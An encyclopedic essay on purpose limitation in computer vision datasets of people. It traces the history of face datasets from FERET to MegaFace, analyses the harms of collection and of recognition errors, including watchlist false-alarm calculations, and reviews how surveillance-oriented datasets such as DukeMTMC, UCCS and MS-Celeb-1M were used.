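# Purpose limitation in computer vision datasets of people

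## Datasets of people and what it means to limit their purpose

Purpose limitation is the principle that data collected for one stated purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. In computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images, the principle concerns the photographs and video that researchers, companies and governments use to build systems for recognising faces, following pedestrians or describing a scene to a blind user. Some of the people in those images posed for them, while others do not know that the collection exists. The files are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy can use it in ways its makers never planned.

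*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a workshop paper from Cornell University, uses the term people-centric datasets for image collections of faces, of people, and of other scenes that feature people. The last group is easy to overlook because nobody set out to collect the people in it, yet a dataset of street scenes may contain thousands of recognisable passers-by. A data subject is a person whose image is in the dataset. Observed persons are the people on whom an operator later uses the finished system. They are usually a different group, so a dataset can affect people who never appeared in it.

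### Images, labels and tasks

A people-centric dataset pairs images with labels. A label may be the name of the person pictured, an attribute such as age, or a longer description. Many datasets also include metadata, which is information about how and when an image was made. In FERET, a US government face database of the 1990s, each file name encodes a number for the person, the angle of the head and the date of the photograph. Researchers can use those details to check whether a program still recognises someone a year later.

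Developers use such data to train a model or to test it. In training, the model predicts a label for each image, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. In testing, the developer runs the trained model on images not used in training and counts the mistakes. A dataset with a fixed task and scoring method is a benchmark, which lets rival teams compare results.

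The comparison is fair only if training and test images are kept separate. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Mattar and colleagues, 2008) sets out a protocol for doing this with the dataset usually known as LFW. When the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, nobody in the training images appears in the test images, so a model cannot score well by memorising faces. The protocol reserves one portion of the data for experiments and another for the final score, which is averaged over ten separate splits. Huang and colleagues asked researchers to use the final-score portion sparingly, ideally once, because picking the best of many attempts on it inflates the result.

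A dataset's labels strongly affect what it can be used to train or test. Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a woman in a green coat leaving a courthouse with a guard behind her. Each of the field's main tasks requires different labels for that picture.

| Task | Question | What the photograph needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Where are the faces or people? | The coordinates of a box around each face or body |
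| Face verification (one-to-one) | Do two images show the same person? | A second photograph, and a mark of "same" or "different" for the pair |
| Face identification (one-to-many) | Which person on a list is this, if any? | The woman's name or number, and labelled photographs of the people on the list |
| Person re-identification | Where does this person appear in footage from other cameras? | A box around her whole body, and a number that follows her from camera to camera; no name is necessary |
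| Attribute classification | What characteristics does this person have? | Marks such as "glasses: no", "smiling: yes" or an age |
| Image description | What is happening in the picture? | A sentence such as "A woman in a green coat walks down courthouse steps" |

*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a historical survey of face datasets, uses the terms detection, verification and identification in the same senses, and groups attributes of the face under "facial analysis". Older papers sometimes use the terms differently. Huang and colleagues called the one-to-many task "face verification" and the one-to-one task "pair matching", so a reader who assumes the current meanings may misread their section on intended uses.

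The photograph is the same in every row of the table, so anyone who holds it can move it from one task to another by adding labels. Huang and colleagues noted that BioID, an older face detection dataset, had no names attached and would need manual labelling before anyone could use it for recognition. The only obstacle was the labour. The *Labeled Faces in the Wild* home page links to gender labels that two outside researchers, Afifi and Abdelhamed, produced in 2017. They started from attribute values that another team had computed for the same faces, ran each person's first name through an online service that guesses gender, and then went through the images by eye three times.

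### From posed portraits to scraped photographs

Raji and Fried catalogued 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, with about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. A few datasets account for much of these totals. One dataset of celebrities contributes 50 million of the images, and a test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran contributes 14.4 million of the people, or roughly four in five. The survey covers face recognition and facial analysis but leaves out video and whole-body datasets, so it has little bearing on person re-identification.

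In 1964, before the first dataset in the survey, Woodrow Bledsoe tried to match a photograph of a suspect to a book of mugshots by comparing measured distances between facial features. An undisclosed intelligence agency funded the work, and his program handled about 40 pictures an hour. For the next three decades, images were scarce and slow to process. Researchers had to recruit models, hire photographers, control the lighting and mark the features of each face by hand. Raji and Fried found that papers describing such photo shoots often explicitly mention the subjects' consent.

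The first large collection came from the US Department of Defense. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, the department's counterdrug technology office sponsored the FERET programme to develop automatic face recognition that would assist security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. Until then, most research groups had tested on their own pictures of fewer than 50 people and reported success rates above 95%, and nobody could compare the claims. A team under Harry Wechsler at George Mason University held 15 photography sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, using the same physical set-up each time, and collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Some sitters returned more than two years after their first session, so researchers could for the first time study how changes in appearance over a year affect recognition. The programme cost over $6.5 million. NIST reports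 that more than 100 groups outside the programme have received part of the database, and that many of the algorithms in the FERET tests became the basis of commercial systems.

Posed portraits lacked variety, and early commercial products could fail when the light changed, or when a person aged, smiled or put on a scarf. LFW, the best-known benchmark of scraped faces, was released in 2007 as an attempt to supply that variety. It contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, which its makers collected from news articles on the web. The photographers had not taken the pictures with machine recognition in mind. LFW was made from an earlier dataset, known informally as "Faces in the Wild", in which a program had identified people by analysing the photographs together with their captions. Huang and colleagues explain that the earlier dataset's creators did not intend it as training or test data, but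 that various researchers had made their own subsets of it anyway, and that this demand justified a clean version.

LFW prompted what Raji and Fried call a "flurry" of web-scraped face datasets, many of which drew on image searches, Flickr or YouTube without consent. Other researchers filmed real or staged surveillance scenes. A second push toward scale followed in 2014, when Facebook presented DeepFace, a recognition model trained on four million images of more than 4,000 people from its own site. DeepFace reached 97.35% accuracy on LFW, close to human performance at the time. The average face dataset in the survey grew from about 11,000 images in 1996–2007 to 46,000 in 2007–2014 and 2.6 million after 2014.

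As the numbers grew, the stated purposes widened from security and policing to include advertising, customer demographics and monitoring users' engagement. Attribute classification also became a common task. CelebA, a 2015 dataset, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each image, including "chubby" and "attractive". Raji and Fried regard "attractive" as impossible to define consistently.

Raji and Fried conclude that face recognition is historically a technology for identifying suspects, and that its commercial uses are a later reframing. The evidence is strong for Bledsoe's work, FERET and the NIST tests, whose sponsors were open about their aims. It is weaker for LFW, because Huang and colleagues wrote about searching the web and tagging personal photographs with names, and the National Science Foundation funded them. Still, a program performs the same operation whether it names faces in a family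 album or in a police file, even if its stated purpose changes.

Several creators withdrew their scraped datasets in response to criticism in 2019, the last year the survey covers, but scraping continued. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines the legal and technical privacy risks of DataComp CommonPool, a large web-scraped machine learning dataset that includes images of people.

### A promise about use

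The idea of limiting data to its original purpose predates these datasets. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed five principles for computerised records about people. The third holds that individuals must have a way to prevent information obtained for one purpose from being used for others without their consent. One of the committee's main examples was the Social Security number, which was expanding beyond its original role and becoming an all-purpose identifier. The committee also observed that computers had created a new class of record keepers, technical staff who had little contact with the people who supplied the data or those who used it, and a graduate student who downloads a face dataset today is in much the same position.

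Purpose limitation can be understood as a promise to the people pictured about how their images will be used. When datasets were made in photo shoots, someone was present to make that promise. Raji and Fried quote the report on a NIST test from 2000, which describes its subjects as unpaid volunteers who had been "briefed on the purpose of their participation". Whether such a promise is kept depends on people who never met the volunteers. The *Color FERET Database Release Agreement* commits researchers to part of it. NIST gives access case by case to face recognition researchers, who must agree not to redistribute the database and to print its images only in technical publications about face recognition, at most 15 at a time.

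FERET portraits have nevertheless ended up on gallery walls. The artist Trevor Paglen came across them nearly a decade ago and has exhibited a selection as "It Began as a Military Experiment", with small white letters over the points on each face that an algorithm measures. Palumbo (2026), in *These were the ‘Adams and Eves’ of facial recognition technology*, reports that the sitters were government employees and describes the government datasets that Paglen was researching as in the public domain. This description seems at odds with the terms of the release agreement. Whatever the pictures' legal status, people who sat for a defence research project in the 1990s could hardly have foreseen that their portraits would be exhibited as art. The exhibition may not harm them, and many viewers will think it valuable, but it plainly uses the portraits for a different purpose.

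*An Ethical Highlighter* points out that people who agree to appear in a dataset do not agree to every possible use of it, and advises creators to tell subjects how far the purposes extend. The problem is worse with scraped images, because nobody asked the people pictured anything. A statement of purpose on the dataset's website is then written for other researchers, and at best the data subjects benefit from it without knowing.

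The problem also extends to models trained on the images. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) describe patients who consent to the use of their medical data in clinical research. A model trained on that data could later help an insurer score risks or an employer screen applicants, even if the patients' records never leave the hospital. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore argue that purpose limitation, already a principle of European data protection law, should cover trained models as well as data.

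### Stated purpose, technical fitness and actual use

Disputes about datasets often confuse what the makers say a dataset is for, what its images and labels are well suited for, and what people actually use it for. LFW is an example of how much these can differ.

LFW's stated purpose has shifted. The 2008 paper covers both one-to-one and one-to-many recognition, and suggests that algorithms trained on LFW could be used directly in web search applications. The home page now describes a narrower purpose, which is to help researchers advance face verification, not to test commercial algorithms thoroughly before deployment. The makers added a disclaimer about the limits of the data only around 2020, more than a decade after the release.

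Technical suitability sets different limits on a dataset's use. LFW has very few children, no babies, hardly anyone over 80 and relatively few women, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a system will work for those groups. According to the home page, performance on verification is also a poor guide to performance on one-to-many search. But the names that make verification possible also allow identification, and 158 people in the dataset have at least ten photographs each. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, describes both tasks for the same images.

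By January 2014, the makers' own results page had begun listing scores for commercial systems, including products from VisionLabs, Face++ and Baidu. A company that treats such a score as proof that its product is ready for sale goes beyond the stated purpose and relies on data that cannot support the conclusion. A developer who trains an identification system on the same faces may also depart from the purpose on the home page, but the data is reasonably well suited to that job. Warnings about accuracy address only the first problem.

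A use can also respect a dataset's stated purpose and still fail because the data doesn't suit that purpose. FERET's sponsors wanted tools for police and security staff, who often work with faces seen at odd angles and in poor light, but the database consisted of portraits taken under semi-controlled conditions. Better data would have closed that gap and made the resulting systems more effective against the people they were meant to find.

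## How a stated purpose determines which harms can be foreseen

As the FERET case suggests, a dataset that fits its purpose can do more harm than one that doesn't, so predicting the harm requires examining the purpose and the data together. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, by Margot Hanley and colleagues, offers a framework for this.

### The ethical highlighter

Hanley and colleagues picked 14 people-centric datasets that researchers used widely or that had drawn public criticism. All had been publicly available, but 11 had since gone offline. The team collected objections from academics and journalists until they found no new kinds. They sorted the objections by the type of wrong (nine types, including privacy, fairness, offence and property rights) and by the part of the dataset's development in which it arose. Because the team selected datasets partly for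 the criticism they had drawn, the 11 withdrawals do not show how often datasets go wrong.

The framework has four components. Creation covers where the images come from and how people clean and label them. Composition is what the finished dataset contains and which groups are missing from it. Distribution is how the makers release the dataset and on what terms. Purpose covers why the dataset exists, its intended uses and what its makers optimised it for.

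Hanley and colleagues describe purpose as frequently "relational," meaning that problems usually come from how it combines with one of the other components. For example, a set of faces may work well for generating synthetic portraits but produce a biased system when used to train face recognition. The researchers make an exception for purposes that are wrong in themselves, such as telling gay people from straight people by their faces.

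Their own cases support this claim unevenly. MegaFace, a face recognition dataset, fits it well. Photographers had released 69% of its images under licences that ruled out commercial use, yet companies obtained the dataset, so its distribution did not restrict it to research. Brainwash fits less well. Its makers collected images from a webcam in a San Francisco café for detecting people in crowds, a fairly mild purpose. Critics objected that the customers had received no notice, a complaint they could have made whatever the images were for. The faults in the labels of ImageNet, a large general image collection, also hardly depend on purpose, since it is hard to think of an ordinary image-sorting task that needs slurs. A team that included some of ImageNet's makers judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive.

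Two datasets filmed on university campuses fit the claim less well. Duke MTMC contained footage of students for research on tracking people across several cameras. The researchers later acknowledged that they had departed from the plan their ethics board approved, by filming outdoors and by releasing the data without protections. UnConstrained College Students presented it as an advantage that its subjects were photographed from far away without their knowledge. Images of unaware people are the best training data available for a system meant to recognise people who are not posing. The dataset is objectionable because the way it was made suits its purpose.

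"Relational" is still a fair description, as long as it covers good matches as well as bad ones. A reviewer who looked only for mismatches would have found little wrong with the covert filming in either campus dataset.

### From purpose to affected people

Hanley and colleagues advise creators to keep a clear purpose in mind throughout a dataset's creation, composition and distribution, but leave a practical procedure for later work. One workable order is to settle the purpose first, then the task, the labels, the source of the images, the likely users and the people affected.

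Suppose a museum wants to know how crowded its rooms are. This requires detecting people but not identifying them, so the labels are boxes around bodies. A camera near the ceiling is enough, and the museum could film people hired to walk around on a day when it is closed. The dataset's likely users are other venues and the firms that sell them counting systems. The people affected are visitors, and the foreseeable harms are small: some discomfort at the cameras, and miscounts, which may be worse for wheelchair users if the footage contains none.

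If the museum instead wants to recognise visitors it has banned, the task becomes identification. The labels must include identities, and the images must show each face clearly, several times, in different light. Shops, landlords and police forces also become likely users. A wrong match can get an innocent visitor thrown out, and a correct one lets a guard follow someone from room to room. The museum can foresee all this from the change in purpose, before it installs a camera.

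The last step is easier if the creator keeps four sets of people apart:

- Data subjects, who bear the harms of collection, such as exposure or loss of control over their pictures.
- Observed persons, who bear the finished system's mistakes, and sometimes its successes.
- People who rely on the output, such as a guard, a phone's owner or a blind user. A wrong answer misleads them.
- Groups, which can lose out even when no single member can point to an injury.

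One person can belong to several of these sets. Systems that search for people also need a reference list of known faces to compare new ones against, and someone on that list may never have appeared in the training data. In a 2026 trial of live face recognition in Western Australia, the list held police images of wanted people and suspects, as well as missing persons and others who might be at risk.

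Harm to groups is the hardest to attribute. A street camera may lead people to avoid a clinic or a demonstration, even if it never misidentifies anyone. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that Western Australia's independent privacy watchdog warned of "collective privacy" harm from the state police's trial of live facial recognition. The police had foreseen some of this harm. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, commanders applied extra scrutiny before authorising cameras near hospitals, schools and places of worship.

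### Being seen and being mis-seen

*Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (Xiang, 2022) distinguishes harms that arise when developers build a system from harms that arise when it performs badly in use. A person is “seen” when developers collect and process images of their face or body to build a system. A person is “mis-seen” when the finished system misses their face, confuses them with someone else or mislabels what they are doing.

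The harms caused by recognition errors are fairly concrete. When Florida began using face verification for unemployment benefits, applicants whom the software failed to verify waited two to six hours for a video call. Relatives who look alike may be able to unlock each other's phones. In 2019 US police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a faulty face recognition match. He spent ten days in jail and paid close to $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed. Other harms concern how a system represents people, as when Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas.

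The harms of being seen are harder to specify. US courts have mentioned identity theft and surveillance, but Xiang doubts that using an image only to develop a system adds much to either risk. An impostor can already build a three-dimensional model of a face from any public photograph, and a search system can find only the people on its reference list, whether or not their images helped develop it. The remaining harm is the loss of control, including knowing that one's picture is helping to build a technology one opposes.

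This argument is convincing for anonymous faces but weaker for datasets that include names. MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset, paired images with the identities of some 100,000 people, and a collection like that could, with little extra work, serve as a reference list for identifying people. Xiang accepts that the argument depends on how easily someone can attach an identity to an image, and that face search engines have made this much easier.

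Reducing the harm of being mis-seen can increase the harm of being seen, because developers often reduce recognition errors by collecting more images of the people on whom a system fails. IBM released its Diversity in Faces dataset in 2019 to reduce such errors, and the response was favourable at first. Journalists then pointed out that the photographs came from Flickr, where the licences covered copyright but the people pictured had not agreed to their use in training face recognition. Lawsuits followed, and IBM ended its face recognition programme, partly because of the controversy. Staying out of such datasets does not protect people from face recognition. Xiang notes that US police used these systems on Black people even though the training data contained too few of them for the systems to work well.

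Better accuracy also makes a system more likely to correctly recognise someone who would rather not be found, an effect that neither of Xiang's terms captures. Xiang sets this aside as a question about deployment, but for some critics it is the main question. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

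### A watchlist calculation

An invented example shows how these harms add up. A camera scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are on a watchlist. The system's false match rate is 0.1%, which here means that it sets off an alarm for one in every thousand people not on the list. Its hit rate is 90%, so it recognises nine in ten people who are on the list.

- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
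- Listed people missed: 1

The system classifies 99.9% of passers-by correctly, yet 100 of its 109 alarms (about 92%) are wrong. People not on the list outnumber the ten people on it by 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate in the larger group produces more alarms than a high hit rate in the smaller one.

The length of the list matters too, because the software compares every face with every entry. If each comparison has a probability *f* of producing a false match and the list has *N* entries, the chance that an unlisted passer-by matches at least one entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. This is roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. To keep the false match rate per passer-by at 0.1% with 5,000 entries, the software can make only about one error in five million comparisons.

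The 0.1% target is realistic. The UK Home Office adopted it for a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, which used lists of up to 4,868 people. Biometric Update reports that the cameras scanned about 7,500 faces and produced no incorrect alerts, whereas a rate of 0.1% would have produced seven or eight.

Larger deployments have done far better than the target. Between June and October 2026, Western Australia Police Force scanned 1,380,882 faces and received 292 alerts, of which 9 were wrong. The force reports this as 0.00065% of scans, a rate at which the invented camera would raise fewer than one false alarm instead of 100. About 3% of alerts were wrong, which is the more useful figure for an officer deciding whether to trust one. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* describes a steep drop in incorrect alerts since South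 Wales Police began using the technology in 2017.

Part of this success comes from the choice of threshold, the similarity score above which the system raises an alert. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, London's Metropolitan Police gives its minimum as 0.6 and its usual setting as 0.64. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more listed people. The police results don't include these misses because nobody knows how many listed people walked past unnoticed. The published Australian figures therefore contain no hit rate to compare with the 90% in the example.

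The harm from a false alarm depends on how officers respond. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* covers London from September 2024 to September 2025, when police scanned over three million faces and the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But Shaun Thompson, whom a camera misidentified in February 2024, described being stopped as "intimidating" and "aggressive".

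Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were Black and the system wrongly flagged all ethnic groups at the same rate, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a third were Black, this would happen about 0.3% of the time. The police also cite independent testing that found the system balanced across ethnicity and gender at its usual settings, so the ten cases are a reason to keep checking but do not prove bias.

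If the invented system improved to the Australian false alarm rate and a hit rate of 99%, almost nobody would be stopped by mistake, and the camera would find practically all ten people on the list. This would benefit potential victims if the people listed were wanted for violent crimes. But if they were journalists whom a government wanted to follow, every correct match would do harm, so the more accurate system would harm them more.

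The camera still scans people who are not on the watchlist. At the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, police in Western Australia scanned 223,749 faces and arrested three people. The force points out that its system blurs the faces of people not on the list and deletes their data immediately, which limits what later users can do with it. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to the scanning itself, which it says treats millions of innocent people like suspects. Higher accuracy does not address this objection, and may lead to more scanning. After a year in which no false alert led to an arrest, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would expand its deployments.

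### The same model in a phone and in an aid for a blind user

A company could use the model from the first version of the watchlist example to unlock phones. At the same error rates, an owner who unlocks the phone 50 times a day would have to type a passcode about five times, and if a thousand strangers each tried once, about one would get in. A manufacturer would probably choose a stricter threshold, but keeping the rates the same makes the two uses easier to compare. The owner is both the person observed and the person who relies on the result, so nearly all the harms and benefits fall on someone who chose the feature and can turn it off.

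Next, suppose a blind user stores photographs of 20 friends on a wearable device that speaks a friend's name when that friend approaches. In one month the user meets these friends 100 times and passes 2,000 strangers. The device announces 90 of the meetings, misses 10 and gives two strangers the name of a friend. About 2% of its announcements are wrong, compared with 92% of the alarms on the street. The rates of missed and false matches are the same in both cases, but friends make up a much larger share of the people the device scans.

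| Use | False match | Miss | Correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist camera | Police may stop an innocent passer-by | A listed person walks on, at the risk of any potential victims | Police find the person, for good or ill depending on the list |
| Phone unlocking | A stranger or relative opens the phone, and the owner loses privacy or money | The owner types a passcode | The owner gets in |
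| Aid for a blind user | The user greets a stranger, or trusts one | The user passes a friend without knowing it | The user knows who is there; the friend can no longer pass unnoticed |

Like the phone's owner, the blind user bears most of the device's errors, but the device mostly observes other people. The 2,000 strangers have no more say in being observed than pedestrians in front of a police camera. The consequences for them are much milder, provided that the device discards their faces and the list contains only friends. A stalker could load a photograph of one person onto the same device and use it to find them.

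In all three cases, the model was trained on the same pictures of the same people, collected with or without their consent. Those people may approve of one use and detest another.

### What a creator could have known

Dataset creators can reasonably be expected to foresee harms that follow from their own decisions. Brainwash's creators knew that the café's customers had not agreed to be filmed. MS-Celeb-1M began with a list of a million supposed celebrities that included journalists and privacy advocates, and its creators could have seen that the list was too broad by looking through the names. ImageNet's creators could have read its category names before attaching them to photographs.

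Even this kind of harm can be hard to detect. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) notes that dataset creators often need demographic labels to find unwanted biases, but may not have them because of the privacy of the people pictured. Checking whether a system will mis-see a group can therefore require collecting more information about its members, so the conflict Xiang describes also arises at this earlier stage.

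Other harms depend on what later users do. Gebru and colleagues state that creators cannot in general anticipate every use or misuse of a dataset. The creator of a face dataset does not compile the watchlist, set the threshold or decide what an officer does after an alert. In Western Australia, an alert is not in itself grounds for an arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police in Florida who treated possible matches as sufficient cause for arrest, instead of as leads that needed independent investigation.

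Nevertheless, anyone creating a dataset today can foresee such arrests. Parks's arrest in 2019, and similar cases that journalists reported in the following years, made it predictable that some police force would misuse a match, even if nobody could say which force or when. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* was released in 2007, before there was any record of such cases. It would be unfair to judge it by them, but it is fair to expect more of somebody who releases a new dataset of named faces now.

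Technical change has also affected which harms a dataset's creator can foresee. A creator who published unnamed faces in 2014 might have thought them anonymous, before face search engines made it easy to identify people. The likely uses of a dataset have also become harder to predict, because developers commonly train a general model on a large dataset and then adapt it to a specific task with a smaller one. Xiang gives the example of Amazon's Rekognition, a set of ready-made vision models. Amazon suggests harmless uses for its face analysis, such as choosing the best profile picture, but in theory a customer could use the emotion labels to monitor students or screen job applicants.

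The six steps give limited results for images that go into a general model. If the stated purpose is only "computer vision research", it does not specify the task, the likely users or the people observed, so the creator can predict little beyond the harms of collecting the images. The museum that wrote down "count the visitors in each room" could predict much more, and would also notice if someone proposed adding names.

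## Datasets made for recognition and surveillance

Some dataset creators stated a specific purpose, such as following people from camera to camera or recognising people who did not know they were being photographed. Much of the public record of who used these datasets comes from MegaPixels, later renamed Exposing.ai, a project run by the researcher Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace. Their *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) explains how they collected research papers that cited a dataset, checked which ones had used it, and mapped the institutions behind them. This method can show that a company or a military university ran experiments on a dataset, but not that anyone sold or deployed a product trained on it, and it misses users who never published.

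| Dataset | Contents | Source of the images | Makers stopped distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | Over 2 million video frames of about 2,000 people | Eight cameras on a US campus, 2014 | April 2019 |
| Brainwash | 11,917 images with 81,973 marked heads | A café webcam in San Francisco, 2014 | June 2019 |
| UnConstrained College Students | 16,149 photographs of over 1,700 people | A long-range camera in a university office, 2012–2013 | April 2019; later reissued |
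| MS-Celeb-1M | About 10 million images of about 100,000 people | Web searches for names | By June 2019 |
| MegaFace | About 4.75 million faces with 672,057 identities | Flickr, a photo-sharing site | June 2020 |

### Cameras on a campus and in a café

DukeMTMC is named after multi-target, multi-camera tracking, which means following many people at once as they move from one camera's view to another's. Researchers at Duke University and a university in Modena, Italy, published the dataset in 2016 to speed up work on that task. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study. Each camera recorded 85 minutes of video on one day in March, when the researchers knew that students would be walking between classes. Tracking doesn't require names, but it carries a foreseeable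 risk that an operator who learns someone's name at one camera will attach it to that person's whole route.

Duke's ethics board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request. The filming instead took place outdoors, and the data was shared on a public website. The site went offline on 25 April 2019, after press reports led the board to investigate.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the project, apologised for both departures in The Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He also defended the work, saying that his group studied the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other", and had no interest in anyone's identity. Posters at every entrance to the filmed area described the research and told people how to have their data erased, and nobody asked for this. Critics often say that the students had no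 notice. The posters are evidence against that, although it is unclear how many passers-by read them. But the offer to erase data lost most of its value once strangers could download the files. Tomasi's description of his interests may well be accurate, but the dataset consists of people walking to class, and its creators named surveillance and security as applications in a 2017 paper.

Harvey and LaPlace verified 143 papers from China that used DukeMTMC, nearly half of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and the companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. The New York Times had named all four companies as suppliers of face recognition to police tracking the Uyghur minority. Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security were also involved in research with the data. Harvey and LaPlace point out that these papers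 "align perfectly with the original intent" of the dataset. Better tracking is useful to a company equipping the police as well as to a laboratory studying motion, so a rule against incompatible uses would have stopped few of the papers, if any.

Researchers at Stanford University made the Brainwash dataset for detecting people in crowds. Its labels mark heads without naming anyone. According to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020), the researchers collected the footage from a café camera that streamed live on the internet. Anyone could watch the customers on the live stream, but the dataset lets people study the same footage of them for years.

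That loss of privacy was the main harm to foresee, because a box around a head doesn't identify anyone. But head detection is an early step in many systems that do identify people. Harvey and LaPlace's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) lists two papers by researchers affiliated with China's National University of Defense Technology, and one in which Megvii used the café images to test whether models trained on its own crowd dataset worked on other data. Stanford removed the files at the depositor's request.

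### Unawareness as a merit

The creators of UnConstrained College Students (UCCS) worked openly on surveillance. They placed a camera with an 800 mm lens in an office at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs and took one photograph a second of a pavement at least 100 metres away while students were changing classes. *Face Detection on Surveillance Images* (2019) notes that a student with a class at 12:30 on Mondays and Wednesdays would appear on almost every Monday and Wednesday. The researchers therefore had pictures of the same faces on different days, and because the image files included the date and time, they also recorded the students' routines.

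Günther, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge*, report that the students, unaware of the camera, looked at their phones or talked to friends as they walked, which gave a wide variety of poses. The same design creates a foreseeable harm, because a system that does well on these images can identify people from too far away for them to notice the camera or avoid it.

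According to Harvey and LaPlace's *UCCS* (2021), the dataset's funders included the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for the US intelligence services, and US Special Operations Command. Terrance Boult, one of the dataset's creators, replied that he had given no data to any government agency and that none seemed to have downloaded it. He said the funding was for assessing the state of the art. His reply does not address the dataset's purpose, since an agency that pays for a contest in long-range recognition can learn which methods work without handling the photographs. Harvey and LaPlace found at least four papers that used the dataset, including work from Beihang University, which does research for China's military.

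*Watchlist Challenge* (Kasım, Boult and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest that used UCCS again. Participants searched 57,368 faces for people on a watchlist of 1,000. The best system recognised 92% of the listed faces when the organisers allowed an average of one false identification per image. When they allowed only one per thousand images, no system recognised more than about 16%. Kasım and colleagues acknowledge that watchlists can lead to innocent people being targeted. Counting false identifications in a contest could help reduce that risk.

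In response to earlier criticism, Kasım and colleagues state that a review board had approved the collection, and they removed the metadata that revealed details of how the pictures were taken. This makes a student's timetable harder to reconstruct, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating Harvey and LaPlace's analysis, which found that the camera had been busiest around noon on Tuesdays. Kasım and colleagues still present the students' unawareness as one of the features that make the dataset suitable. One co-author works for Brazil's Federal Police and another for Dermalog, a company that sells face recognition.

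### Private people as celebrities and distractors

Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft made MS-Celeb-1M so that software could recognise a million celebrities and link each face to an entry in a database of facts (*MS-Celeb-1M*, 2016). They expected this to help caption pictures and analyse news video. They chose celebrities because the public is interested in them, and because researchers could redistribute pictures of them, unlike the labelled photographs that security departments hold.

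The word "celebrity" does not fit most of the people Guo and colleagues selected. They ranked people by how often web documents mentioned them and kept the top million, but more than 90% of those people appeared in fewer than 30 documents each. Many working journalists and academics would be mentioned that often. To encourage systems with wide coverage, Guo and colleagues drew about a quarter of the people in their test from this obscure 90%. They could have foreseen from this design alone that a successful system would identify people who were barely public.

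Microsoft distributed images of about 100,000 people and only the names of the other 900,000. Harvey and LaPlace's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) distinguishes between these groups. The first included the artist Ai Weiwei (220 images), the film-maker Laura Poitras (104) and 798 people whom Harvey and LaPlace identified as journalists. The digital rights activist Jillian York and Trevor Paglen, the artist who exhibited the FERET portraits, were listed by name only. This gave them little protection, because other researchers could use the names to search for images. One project with links to SenseTime did so and gathered about seven million images of another 285,000 people.

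After withdrawing the dataset, Microsoft said the site "was intended for academic purposes", according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. The website had limited the data to non-commercial research, but in 2017 Microsoft ran a contest that companies could enter. The winner, the Beijing firm OrionStar, advertised its result. Huawei, IBM, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii also used the data, as did Microsoft researchers working with colleagues from the National University of Defense Technology.

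In 2021 IPVM, a firm that researches the surveillance industry, found documents about a Chinese system that Huawei and Neusoft were building to track foreign journalists. Huawei had also done research on a dataset containing hundreds of journalists, but Harvey and LaPlace offer no evidence that the dataset contributed to that system.

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015), at the University of Washington, built MegaFace to test face identification at "planetary scale". *The MegaFace Benchmark* mentions that face recognition had failed the police in the search for the Boston Marathon bombing suspect. Because a million celebrities are hard to find, the team took faces from 100 million Flickr photographs that Yahoo had released for general research, drawing on as many users' accounts as they could. These people served as "distractors", the wrong answers among which a program had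 to find the right one. Programs that scored above 95% on LFW, which is comparable to a test with ten distractors, scored between 35% and 75% with a million.

*Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) describes a second version, which offered 4.7 million such faces as training data. The researchers wanted to help groups without private photo collections compete fairly with large companies. The dataset did help them, but it also helped anyone who wanted to search for one private person among millions.

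Harvey and LaPlace's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) lists download requests from Europol, the Danish and Turkish police, and Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of the face search company Clearview AI. These requests show interest in the dataset but don't prove that it was used. The university stopped distributing MegaFace because the contest had ended and the platform was costly to maintain, reasons unrelated to the people pictured.

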